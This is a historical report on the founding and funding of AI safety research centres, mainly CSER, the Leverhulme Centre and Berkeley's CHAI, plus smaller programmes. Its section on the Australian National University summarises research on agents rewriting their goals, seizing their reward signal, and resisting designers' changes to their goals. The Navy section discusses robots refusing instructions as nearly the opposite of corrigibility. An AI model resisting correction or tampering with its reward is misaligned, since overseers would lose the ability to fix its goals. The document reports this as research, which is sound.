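If CSER spread its £2.9 million over three years, it had almost £1 million a year. The Leverhulme Centre had about the same, but had to share it among four universities. The Leverhulme grant's main advantage was that it lasted ten years, which Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, hoped would let talented people expect lasting careers in the field. But postdoc contracts are short even when the grant is long, so lasting careers depended on whether universities would create permanent posts.

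### Why the newer centre studied the present

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the centre would have the long-term safety of AI "at its core" but would be broader than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. The emphasis had shifted by the time the centre opened. The University of Cambridge (2016) gave four examples of the centre's first topics, none of which requires a machine as intelligent as a person: the regulation of autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent algorithms, and the implications of AI for democracy.

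Part of the reason is that the Trust's call asked for a subject that mattered to contemporary societies, and it would have been hard to build links with government and industry on superintelligence alone. The new centre also had little reason to duplicate CSER and FHI, which already covered the extreme risks and were going to collaborate with it.

The subjects had also become more urgent. A system whose decisions nobody can explain is a problem for banks, hospitals and courts even if it falls short of human-level AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI* cites the wide use of AI systems as the reason for the project on trust and transparency, which studies how these systems reach decisions and when they may fail.

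Cave's own views were consistent with this. He told Harry Armstrong, in *AI* (2017), that he did not lie awake worrying about robots with machine guns. He thought a public backlash, like the one against genetically modified food, was at least as big a risk as the technology itself, because it could deprive people of great benefits. He also worried that people would lose their skills by depending on AI. A family doctor who only typed symptoms into a computer and read out the answer would eventually know little medicine, and then nobody could tell when the computer was wrong.

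In his comparison with food, Cave treats public rejection as a loss. This is questionable, because rejection is a loss only if the technology is safe enough to accept, which the centre existed partly to find out. His point about skills is better and also applies to advanced AI, since people who no longer understand a task are poorly placed to supervise a machine that does it.

One project studied what intelligence is. Cave objected to "human-level AI" as a goal because machines are not becoming more like people. A system may be far better than any person at one kind of reasoning and very poor at another, and crows and octopuses show that even evolution has produced very different kinds of intelligence. This matters for long-term forecasts because, if intelligence has many dimensions, there may be no single date on which machines reach human level, and a system could become dangerous while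 it is still worse than people at many things.

### How much of the work was AI safety?

A narrow reading of AI safety covers only catastrophes from very capable future systems, while a broad one also covers serious harm from today's. Nine topics from the centre's early years divide roughly as follows:

| Topic | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasts of AI breakthroughs | Arguably | Yes |
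| Transparency and trust | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes |
| Responsible innovation | No | Yes |
| Democracy | No | Arguably |
| Kinds of intelligence | No | No |
| AI as agents and persons | No | No |
| Stories people tell about AI | No | No |

So one or two of the nine count on the narrow reading, and five or six on the broad one. Several of these classifications are debatable. If methods for explaining a present-day system's decisions also work on much more capable systems, as they might, transparency would belong in the first column too. Research on kinds of intelligence could help people measure what a new system can do.

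These counts don't reflect that some topics had more people and money than others. The only known share of the money suggests a similar proportion. Russell's tenth of the grant almost certainly supported safety research in the narrow sense, and Cambridge's own technical safety post would add to that. Describing the whole £10 million as AI safety funding is therefore misleading, even though CSER developed the proposal. But even a fifth of it would have been about $3 million, nine times Russell's grant from FLI.

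### From two centres to one institute

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) continued after its first grants ended. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching money from donors, to support the centre from 2019 to 2024. Other supporters included the Templeton World Charity Foundation and FLI, along with newer funders of existential risk research such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CSER's research remained broad, and a CSER report from around 2020 lists AI as one of four research areas, alongside biological risks, the global environment, and managing technological risks in general.

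At the time of the Newton grant, Catherine Rhodes, who worked on biological risk, became CSER's executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh took over AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that CSER shared with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Leverhulme Centre says the programme aims to understand how the long-term development of AI can be "demonstrably safe and maximally beneficial". Much of the work that fits the narrow reading was therefore brought together in this shared programme, while the Leverhulme Centre's other programmes dealt with justice, trust, creativity and the nature of intelligence.

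In November 2023 Cambridge put both centres, and a newer one called the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, into an Institute for Technology and Humanity. The BBC's *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* reported that Cave became its director. The centres did not fully merge, since the institute describes itself as home to three centres and they have kept their names. Cambridge thus kept a place for research across departments, while Oxford closed FHI five months later.

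The Leverhulme Centre seems to have lost a partner through that closure. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a University of Cambridge donation appeal online in September 2026, lists spokes only at Imperial and Berkeley.

The ten years of Leverhulme money, counted from the centre's opening, ran out in October 2026. In its appeal, the university invites philanthropists and companies to provide the resources the centre needs, and mentions no later grant of similar size. The Leverhulme Trust opened another competition for ten-year centres in May 2026, again limiting each university to one application, according to the University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026). The Trust is looking for approaches that may establish or reshape a field, which is harder to promise for a centre that has already had ten years to do so.

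## How did Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI begin?

Stuart Russell led the Berkeley spoke of the Leverhulme Centre, but his share of the centre's grant was only about $150,000 a year. In August 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Its first large grant, which CHAI announced on 29 August, was $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy.

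The funding resulted from conversations between Open Philanthropy and Russell rather than a competition. They had discussed support for his work several times, and after Open Philanthropy made advanced AI a major priority for 2016, they began to talk in concrete terms about a new academic centre.

### The founding team and its plans

Eight professors at three universities started the centre:

| University | Professor | Main field |
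|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Stuart Russell (leader) | AI, especially rational decision-making |
| Berkeley | Pieter Abbeel | Robot learning |
| Berkeley | Anca Dragan | Interaction between people and robots |
| Berkeley | Tom Griffiths | Psychology and cognitive science |
| Cornell | Bart Selman | Automated reasoning and planning |
| Cornell | Joseph Halpern | Reasoning about knowledge and uncertainty |
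| Michigan | Michael Wellman | Game theory and electronic markets |
| Michigan | Satinder Singh Baveja | Reinforcement learning |

Russell, Selman and Wellman already held grants from the 2015 competition. Griffiths, the only one of the eight from outside computer science, studied how people think, which a machine has to understand to learn their values from their behaviour.

Open Philanthropy listed four kinds of research that the centre might do. One would continue Russell's 2015 project on value alignment by applying inverse reinforcement learning to several sources at once, such as text and video. These sources record far more human behaviour than a robot could observe directly.

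Another dealt with goals that contain words like "health" and "death", which are only partly defined and refer to things a machine cannot always observe directly. A care robot can measure a patient's temperature and pulse, but a patient with perfect readings may still be ill, and doctors disagree about where some illnesses begin. A robot that treats the readings as its goal will pursue good readings even if the patient is ill.

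The centre also planned to study the structure of human value systems, including the implications of people's inconsistency and limited ability to calculate. Owain Evans was working on a similar problem at Oxford.

The remaining questions were conceptual: what an ideal value system would be like, whether values stay stable over the long term, and how to make trade-offs between people. Trade-offs are difficult even for a machine that knows each person's preferences perfectly. Suppose it must choose between two options that affect Ann and Ben, and it adds up how much each values the result.

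| Option | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Total | Total if Ann's numbers are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 11 | 17 |

The machine chooses Y on the first scale and X on the second. Ann would make the same choices for herself on either scale, so the machine cannot learn which one is right by watching her. Somebody has to decide how to compare Ann's gains with Ben's, which is a question for moral philosophy and economics. Russell later joined two philosophers and an economist to teach a graduate course on decisions for many people.

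### The budget and the missing federal grant

Russell estimated that, if fully funded, the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's page on the grant gives approximate figures for his other funding:

| Source | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.11 million |
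| Leverhulme Trust | $1.5 million over ten years | $150,000 |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $340,000 | Not given |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | $280,000 | Not given |
| National Science Foundation (NSF), applied for | $7 million to $10 million over ten years | $0.7 million to $1 million |

Most of the existing money was already committed or soon would be. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, so the centre depended on the grant. Together, the grant and the Leverhulme money came to about $1.26 million a year, which was too little for the centre he had described and less than the low estimate for its first year. Reaching $7 million a year would have required nearly $6 million from other sources, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial sum soon.

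The $5,555,550 total probably includes overhead, since it is exactly $5,050,500 plus 10%, Open Philanthropy's limit on overhead. If that limit already applied in 2016, the centre had about $1.01 million a year for the research itself.

Russell's NSF application was to the Expeditions in Computing programme, with proposals due by January 2017. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision because it expected strong competition and thought secure long-term support would help Russell recruit.

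Russell's application for an NSF Expeditions award almost certainly failed. In early 2018, on dates that fit the round he had entered, the NSF announced three Expeditions awards, each worth $10 million over five years (Wright, 2018, *NSF invests $30 million to pursue transformative advances at frontiers of computing*). One went to a different Berkeley team, led by Ion Stoica, which planned to build secure and explainable systems for making rapid decisions on live data. The other two were for quantum computing and medical imaging. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) also describes an October 2022 meeting as the centre's "first government-funded workshop", which suggests that the NSF had not been funding the centre since 2018.

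At the size of the 2018 awards, success would have brought in $2 million a year, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy was paying.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted an academic centre

Open Philanthropy's main argument for funding the centre was about careers. A student who became curious about AI safety in 2016 had few places to learn about it and few professors who could supervise a thesis on it. Open Philanthropy expected a centre to make the subject easier to discuss, and hoped that more researchers would then choose to work on it. Researchers already working on it might be able to give it more time and do it better.

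It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject within machine learning and AI. Oxford's philosophers could not easily do this, however good their arguments, because a computer science student takes a professional risk by choosing a topic that the field regards as philosophy.

Open Philanthropy added that, in its unfinished study of how new fields grow, successful philanthropic efforts very often seemed to include founding academic centres. This is weaker evidence for centres than it sounds, because donors who failed to build a field may also have tended to found them. The argument about students is better because it identifies a particular obstacle and a way to remove it.

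Much of the case rested on Russell himself. Open Philanthropy thought he was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and that he communicated well and had a good reputation in the field. His textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, had introduced a large share of the world's AI researchers to the subject. He could start a centre without first having to prove he was a serious computer scientist, but few people could replace him if he lost interest or fell ill.

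Russell's hopes for the centre were similar to the donor's. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quotes him as saying that the work FLI had funded was already producing surprising ideas about what safe AI systems might look like. He wanted to find excellent doctoral students and postdocs and "start training the researchers who will take this forward."

### Did the forecast come true?

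Open Philanthropy was experimenting with numerical forecasts about its grants so that it could later check its judgement. It recorded a 50% chance that in two years, by about August 2018, the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have what at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers considered a reasonably good reputation in the field.

The centre almost certainly met the second condition, which was not demanding. Its researchers had published at leading AI conferences by then, and Open Philanthropy gave further support to work with the centre in January 2019. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation from a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, later reported that Open Philanthropy considered CHAI one of the highest-impact organisations working on AI alignment. Founders Pledge is passing on the main funder's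 opinion, so this is not independent praise, but it is relevant because the forecast was about the opinion of that funder's advisers.

It is doubtful that the centre met the spending condition. The founding grant and the Leverhulme money averaged $1.26 million a year, so to spend $2 million a year the centre would have needed another $740,000 from other sources or from spending its grants early. The money from FLI and DARPA could have covered part of the gap for a while. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit outside the university that Open Philanthropy began to fund in July 2017, also paid some of the centre's costs, so the answer depends heavily on whether BERI's spending counted.

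The centre probably missed the spending target in 2018. The NSF award alone would have been enough to reach it. But even a clear miss would not show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 50% chance happen only half the time. We would need many such forecasts to tell whether Open Philanthropy was good at making them.

By 2020 the centre had roughly 25 doctoral students and probably cost close to $2 million a year to run. At $60,000 each, which is less than Open Philanthropy's estimate for a graduate student, the students would have cost $1.5 million, not counting the postdocs or the five staff. This is only a rough estimate, because some students must have had fellowships or other grants.

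In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the centre with a five-year grant, now recorded as $11,955,246 after an update in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The grant averages about $2.4 million a year. Open Philanthropy expected the longer commitment and larger sum to let the centre expand its research and train more students.

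More money for the centre's work went through BERI:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two years of support for the centre and one year for machine-learning researchers hired by BERI | $705,000 |
| A computing cluster and a part-time administrator for it | $1,126,160 |
| Stipends, software and computing for interns | $1,050,000 |

Open Philanthropy made the first of these grants, apparently in November 2019. Good Ventures recorded the grant for the cluster. The internship grant was initially $500,000 over two years, and a May 2025 update more than doubled it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

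With the two direct grants, these bring Open Philanthropy's funding to at least $20.4 million, excluding the earlier support for BERI in 2017 and 2019. Even if the centre spent the 2021 renewal, the cluster money and the internship money within five years, it would average only $2.8 million a year from them, so Russell's $7 million centre does not seem to have materialised.

CHAI also depended heavily on one donor. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, puts Open Philanthropy's total up to June 2022 at more than $17.1 million. By then the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000, so about 95% of the money from those three came from Open Philanthropy. Among its other sponsors, CHAI names only FLI, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University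 of California technology institute.

### The first students and courses

In spring 2016, before the centre began, Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) credits the centre's courses with getting students such as Smitha Milli and Jaime Fernández Fisac interested in its work. Fisac attended the 2016 course, later helped develop the centre's methods, and became a professor at Princeton.

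Dylan Hadfield-Menell was the most important early student. Russell, Dragan and Abbeel supervised him, and he was first author on the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper, published the year the center launched. He later became an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person to win a faculty job at a major university with a talk about the risks of misaligned AI.

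Rohin Shah came to Berkeley to study the theory of programming languages, switched to AI safety and joined the centre in autumn 2017. He started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest that had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020 and had summarised almost 1,500 technical papers. Adam Gleave also arrived in 2017, as did Karthika Mohan, a postdoc who worked on cause and effect.

A second graduate course, on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, followed in autumn 2018. Russell taught it with Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had moved to the centre from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Critch brought with him an unfinished problem about how two computer programs that can read each other's code might come to trust each other. MIRI's researchers had guessed the answer but had struggled to prove it rigorously enough for peer review. While at CHAI, Critch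 finished the proof and published it in a logic journal, which gave academics a version they could check and cite.

The centre also ran two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and its doctoral students supervised interns. In December 2016, it published a reading list for people elsewhere, according to *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

The centre's reports up to 2023 list eleven new doctoral graduates trained by the centre or its professors. Four became professors, at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and three took postdoctoral posts. Two joined DeepMind, one joined the self-driving car company Cruise, and Gleave founded FAR AI, a safety research organisation. Some had only loose ties to the centre. Dorsa Sadigh, the Stanford professor, for example, finished her doctorate in another professor's laboratory in 2017 and came to the centre's work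 through a collaboration with Dragan.

*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) counts six students who finished doctorates and found jobs between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, but one of them, Mohan, had been a postdoc and became an assistant professor at Oregon State. The report also repeats the 2020 description of the centre's size word for word, so the identical numbers are not evidence that the centre had stopped growing.

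### The annual workshop

CHAI has held a workshop nearly every summer or spring since 2017 for professors, students, company researchers and, increasingly, people who work on policy.

| Year | Number of people | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | In person |
| 2018 | 50 | In person |
| 2019 | 90 | In person |
| 2020 | 150 | Online |
| 2021 | Over 150 | Online |
| 2023 | Over 200 | In person |
| 2026 | About 250 invited | In person |

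The workshop grew fivefold in three years, although moving online must have made it easier to attend in 2020. Just over half of that year's participants said it had led them to change their work significantly. That share is impressive, but the organisers chose people largely on past participants' recommendations, so most already cared about the subject and were ready to act on what they heard.

### A centre among computer scientists

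CHAI works inside the Berkeley AI Research Lab, which brings together the university's AI groups. Before the pandemic, its students shared the lab's new 14,000-square-foot space with students working on robots, vision and language. CHAI's students told the centre that this informal contact mattered even more to their training than its courses and seminars.

The centre's position also gave it a way to recruit that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Cambridge centres mostly lacked. Several of its professors sat on the lab's admissions committee, which saw more and more applicants mention CHAI. A record six new doctoral students joined in autumn 2020 to work with Russell and Dragan. Students who came for another subject could also switch without leaving the department, as Shah did. FHI, by contrast, had to offer outsiders a contract of two or three years, and Cambridge's postdocs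 were expected to build careers in their original disciplines.

The centre's professors had permanent university jobs that did not depend on the grant. If the money had run out, the centre would have lost students and staff, but its founders would still have been at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. By contrast, FHI's researchers lost their jobs when Oxford stopped renewing their contracts. BERI gave the centre some further protection from university administration because it could hire people and buy computers itself, and it employed Russell's assistant.

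Russell wanted to change how all of AI worked, which he thought a "relatively small and cloistered" safety community could not do. The centre therefore sent most of its papers to the main conferences on machine learning, AI and robotics, where reviewers with no interest in existential risk would judge them. Computer scientists could see from these papers that it was possible to work on the problem, and not just be persuaded by philosophers that it existed.

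The arrangement had drawbacks. Conference reviewers reward clear results on problems that can be stated today, so questions about very capable future systems can lose out to better-defined ones. The professors also kept their other research interests. The 54 papers that CHAI counted in the 18 months to the end of 2021 include several on making ordinary learning algorithms faster or more efficient, which count as AI safety only under a broad definition. Companies wanted the same people, too. Abbeel worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, as the centre was starting.

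Philosophers taught on the 2020 course at Berkeley, and Niko Kolodny, who chaired the philosophy department, became an affiliate. But they advised on a project that computer scientists had designed, whereas at Oxford a philosopher set the agenda and hired the computer scientists.

### Russell's role and the centre to 2026

Russell also contributed to the field outside his own department. He sat on the advisory boards of MIRI, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and helped organise the conferences that followed the one in Puerto Rico. In 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, in which he argues that AI's "standard model", where people give a machine a fixed objective, is a mistake, and that machines should remain uncertain about what people want.

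The fourth edition of his textbook, in 2020, may have done more. It explained the risks of fixed objectives and most of the technical ideas from the centre's papers. Almost 1,500 universities used the book, so students at universities with no safety researchers could now learn about these ideas in an ordinary AI course.

As Russell became better known, he spent more time lecturing and working with governments. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, and his 2023 report mentions hundreds of talks and media appearances in one year. He also became the first director of Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. Mark Nitzberg, a computer vision researcher who had founded companies and worked at Amazon, became CHAI's executive director.

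The centre's research also broadened. Jonathan Stray, a computer scientist and former journalist, joined in 2021 to work on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and a policy fellow joined in 2022. Russell regards recommender systems as an existing example of machines that pursue the wrong fixed objective, in their case users' attention. This is a reasonable link to the original agenda, but the work also moved the centre closer to the present-day subjects that the Leverhulme Centre had chosen from the start.

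In 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, about 30 doctoral students and postdocs, and five staff. It took on eight doctoral students in the 18 months to the end of 2021, but only two in the year to spring 2023, when four finished. Its present size is harder to establish because its *Our People* page is partly out of date, describing a professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as a future event. The page lists seven of the eight founding professors, still names Nitzberg as executive director, and includes two newer Berkeley professors, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who work mainly on health and society.

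Open Philanthropy's renewal, counted from its award date, ran until January 2026, and the centre was still active after that. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited posters for a June meeting at the Asilomar conference grounds, on subjects from formal verification to the safety of large language models.

Value alignment was also on that list, although Russell has come to dislike the term. In an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he discussed OpenAI's decision to withhold a model that had failed its alignment tests. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he regretted using the word "alignment" in 2014. People had taken it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable.

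## What was under way at other universities by the end of 2016?

By December 2016, several other universities had started programmes on the safety or ethics of AI without money from the 2015 competition, or were about to announce them. None of the programmes below was then a standing centre for AI safety, although the press tended to call any of them a centre. A standing centre employs researchers on one subject and outlasts any single project. A professor with students may do just as much research, but the work can leave when the professor does. A study panel disbands after writing its report, and an announced gift is only a promise of later research.

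| Programme | Status in December 2016 | Money | Researchers at work? | Link to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer (moral robots) | Navy-funded project | $7.5 million over five years | Yes | Indirect: robots of the near future |
| Australian National University (Marcus Hutter) | Professor with students | Unknown | Yes | Direct |
| Louisville (Roman Yampolskiy) | Professor | Unknown | Yes | Direct |
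| Yale (Allan Dafoe) | Professor with an informal group | Little or none | A few, mostly unpaid | Direct: AI strategy |
| Montreal (Yoshua Bengio) | Planned centre | $2.4 million from July 2017 | Students, informally | Direct |
| Stanford (One Hundred Year Study) | Study panel | Endowment of unknown size | Panel had already reported | Two of 18 topics |
| Carnegie Mellon (K&L Gates gift) | Announced gift | $10 million | No | Mostly present-day ethics |
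| MIT and Harvard (ethics fund) | Not yet announced | $27 million | Only on existing projects | Mostly present-day ethics |

### The Navy's moral robots

In May 2014, two months before "Superintelligence" came out, the US Office of Naval Research decided to spend $7.5 million over five years on giving robots a sense of right and wrong (Tucker, 2014, *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*). That was more than the total of FLI's 37 awards in 2015. Spread evenly, it would be $1.5 million a year, nearly as much as AI Impacts counted for the entire AI safety field in 2014.

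Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the project with Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Paul Bello, who ran the programme for the Navy, told Tucker that even unarmed robots might have to make moral decisions, such as whom to evacuate first from a disaster. He did not want the military to be "caught similarly flat-footed" by the ethical questions that self-driving cars had already raised.

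Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) gives the example of a robot medic ordered to deliver urgent medicine to a field hospital. On the way it finds a Marine with a broken thigh bone. If it stops, it may discover that he will bleed to death unless it pulls the leg straight, which will cause him extreme pain. In Bringsjord's design, every decision first goes through a very fast check that only flags moral problems. If the check finds one, the robot reasons more slowly, using logics that can express obligations and exceptions. It should then be able to give people an argument for its choice.

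Bringsjord wanted this second stage because no finite set of rules written in advance could cover everything that happens in a war. Stuart Russell wanted machines to learn people's values from their behaviour, whereas Bringsjord's robot works out the answer from a moral theory. Somebody must still choose that theory, and a problem that the fast check fails to flag never reaches the careful reasoning.

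Malle studied the human side. He told Brown University (2014) that moral competence includes knowing a community's norms, acting on them, noticing when others break them, and being able to justify oneself or apologise. His laboratory planned to test whether people would trust a robot's judgements and leave a relative in its care.

Tufts University lists about twenty papers by the project's researchers from 2014 to 2016. One, from 2015, is about how a robot should refuse an instruction. This is nearly the opposite of corrigibility, which means not resisting correction. The two aims are compatible if a robot may decline an order but never prevents anyone from switching it off. However, a designer who worked on only one aim could easily undermine the other.

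Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert and critic of armed drones, doubted that the project would produce a moral robot. He told Tucker that the machine would follow its designer's idea of ethics without caring about anyone. How the machine behaves may matter more than whether it cares, but Sharkey also feared that the military would extend such a system to weapons that decide whom to kill.

Military funding for this work began before the Navy's. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech began to study ethical robots in 2006 with a grant from the Department of Defense, according to the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*. He thought robots could behave better than soldiers in battle because they would follow the rules of engagement more consistently. But he did not expect them to reason morally like people any time soon, and recommended building them for narrow tasks whose rules engineers could specify.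 The American government had paid for university research on how machines should behave for years before Musk's donation, but did not call it AI safety.

### Small groups in Canberra, Louisville and New Haven

The Australian National University won nothing in the 2015 competition, but in 2016 its researchers were working on the same problems as MIRI. Marcus Hutter, a professor there, had developed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn to pursue goals in any computable environment. No computer could run AIXI, but Hutter's students could use it to prove how very capable agents would behave.

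In one such paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent that can rewrite its own goal would choose to. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its interface that lets it replace the goal of winning with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. The answer depends on how the program evaluates its options. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning if it keeps its goal, and a 5% chance if it changes the goal and stops trying.

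| How the program evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 0.60 | 1.00 | Changes it |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 0.60 | 0.60 | Doesn't mind either way |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will stop trying | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that only the third kind of agent avoids this danger. Earlier work had shown that such an agent could behave optimally without modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that all of its optimal behavior leaves its goal essentially intact. Their model lets the agent make any change to itself at any time, so the result also covers agents with less power to modify themselves.

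The result also implies that an agent that judges everything by its present goal has a reason to stop its designers from changing that goal. Such resistance is useful if they specified the goal correctly but dangerous if they did not, so solving the problem of self-modification can make corrigibility harder to achieve.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, addressed another problem from the research priorities document, that a system might seize control of its own reward signal. They proposed that an agent should treat rewards as evidence about what it ought to value, rather than as the thing to maximise. Similarly, someone who wants a warm room, and not just a high reading, has no reason to hold a match to the thermometer. Everitt and Hutter added a constraint on the agent's actions that removes the incentive to tamper without designers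 having to list every forbidden action.

The group had close links with the older institutes. MIRI (2016) reported that the self-modification paper came out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local meetings MIRI paid for, and that Hutter's team would present two more papers on alignment that July. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired Jan Leike, who had been Hutter's doctoral student. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) listed their own university beside FHI and CHAI as a prominent institution in the field. The comparison is fair for technical work, although they are not neutral judges. They had to infer the group's research agenda from its papers, which suggests that the agenda was informal.

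Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, had been writing on the subject for longer than most. In 2014 he and Kaj Sotala published a survey of the literature. Everitt and colleagues describe it as extensive and used it as the starting point for their own survey. In 2016 Yampolskiy published a classification of the ways in which AI could become dangerous. Little evidence shows how many people worked with him or who paid them, so the safest count for Louisville is one active professor.

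Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale who studied the causes of peace. In February 2017, AI Impacts described his team on the global politics of AI as one of several very small groups then starting to form, mostly with little or no pay. Dafoe worked on AI strategy, and in a 2017 talk he called for research on how countries would probably act as AI became transformative and which policies could secure a good outcome.

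The Yale group seems to have been mainly a seminar and a circle of friends. The Yale Review of International Studies (2018) published a prize essay on international coordination over AI by a student who was introduced to the subject in Dafoe's seminar, Global Politics of AI. The student also thanked eleven other people in "several time zones". Recruiting people this way took few resources, but it didn't depend on Yale. Dafoe built a larger programme at FHI, and his GovAI staff profile, *Allan Dafoe*, now lists him as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

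### Montreal's planned centre

AI Impacts also mentioned a "forthcoming center" under the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, but had no budget figure for it. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), the laboratory that Bengio led at the Université de Montréal. This may be what the plan became, but Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes a research grant to an existing laboratory and mentions no new centre.

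Bengio and his colleagues received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University, also in Montreal, received $800,000. Bengio asked for $400,000 a year because he thought that was all he could use productively on AI safety. His laboratory already had plenty of money, so the main constraint was probably a shortage of people who wanted to work on the subject.

Open Philanthropy wanted to reach the many top machine-learning researchers who spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies. Some of its technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan, but its staff let him and his students choose their own projects. The staff wrote that they would probably not renew the grant if he spent half of it or more on directions they found unpromising. This arrangement gave him much more freedom than FLI gave its grant winners,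 whose work it reviewed every year.

The interest had begun among the students. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 forum discussion, one commenter says that David Krueger, a graduate student, ran AI safety meetings at MILA and did much to interest Bengio. Another remembers Bengio being "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years earlier, and credits FLI's 2017 conference with changing his mind. Both accounts are personal recollections. Bengio had signed FLI's open letter in January 2015, but the letter was mild enough that someone doubtful about AI safety could have signed it. Krueger had also worked on the FHI project about agents that are penalized for observing their rewards, so at least one researcher in Montreal was working on AI safety by the end of 2016.

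Bengio later made safety his main subject. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops technical approaches to AI safety. LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and FLI, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that Bengio's optimism about a technical solution had grown "by a big margin" in a year.

### Stanford's study panel

Eric Horvitz proposed his hundred-year study to Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted in June. In the founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), he explains that he chose a university as the most stable host for such a long project. A standing committee would recruit a new panel every five years. The memo doesn't state a funding amount, but a later presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), describes the study as endowed for as long as Stanford exists.

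Two of the memo's 18 topics are close to AI safety. One covers whether engineers can specify and verify safe behaviour and whether a system can recognise that it doesn't know enough to act. Percy Liang and Thomas Dietterich later won FLI grants for work on the latter question. The other topic is loss of control, including the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence. Horvitz asked what research would help, but also wrote that studies might calm people by showing the feared outcomes were infeasible. Elsewhere in the memo, he worried that such fears could slow useful research.

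The first panel's 17 members, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, published their report in September 2016. It covered eight areas of life in North American cities up to 2030, including transport, health care and work, but left out loss of control over AI. Grosz and Stone (2018) explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the panel concentrated on specialised systems because general intelligence was much further off. The focus on cities also excluded military uses.

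The committee had expected to have several years to prepare but shortened the schedule when public interest in AI grew. The panel drafted much of the report in one day at a conference in February 2016, which was enough time to summarise expert opinion but not to do new research. The report concluded that society was spending too little on research into AI's social effects, and it helped shape a series of White House workshops. Its influence was on policy and public discussion, while safety researchers at Stanford worked on separate grants.

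### The Carnegie Mellon gift

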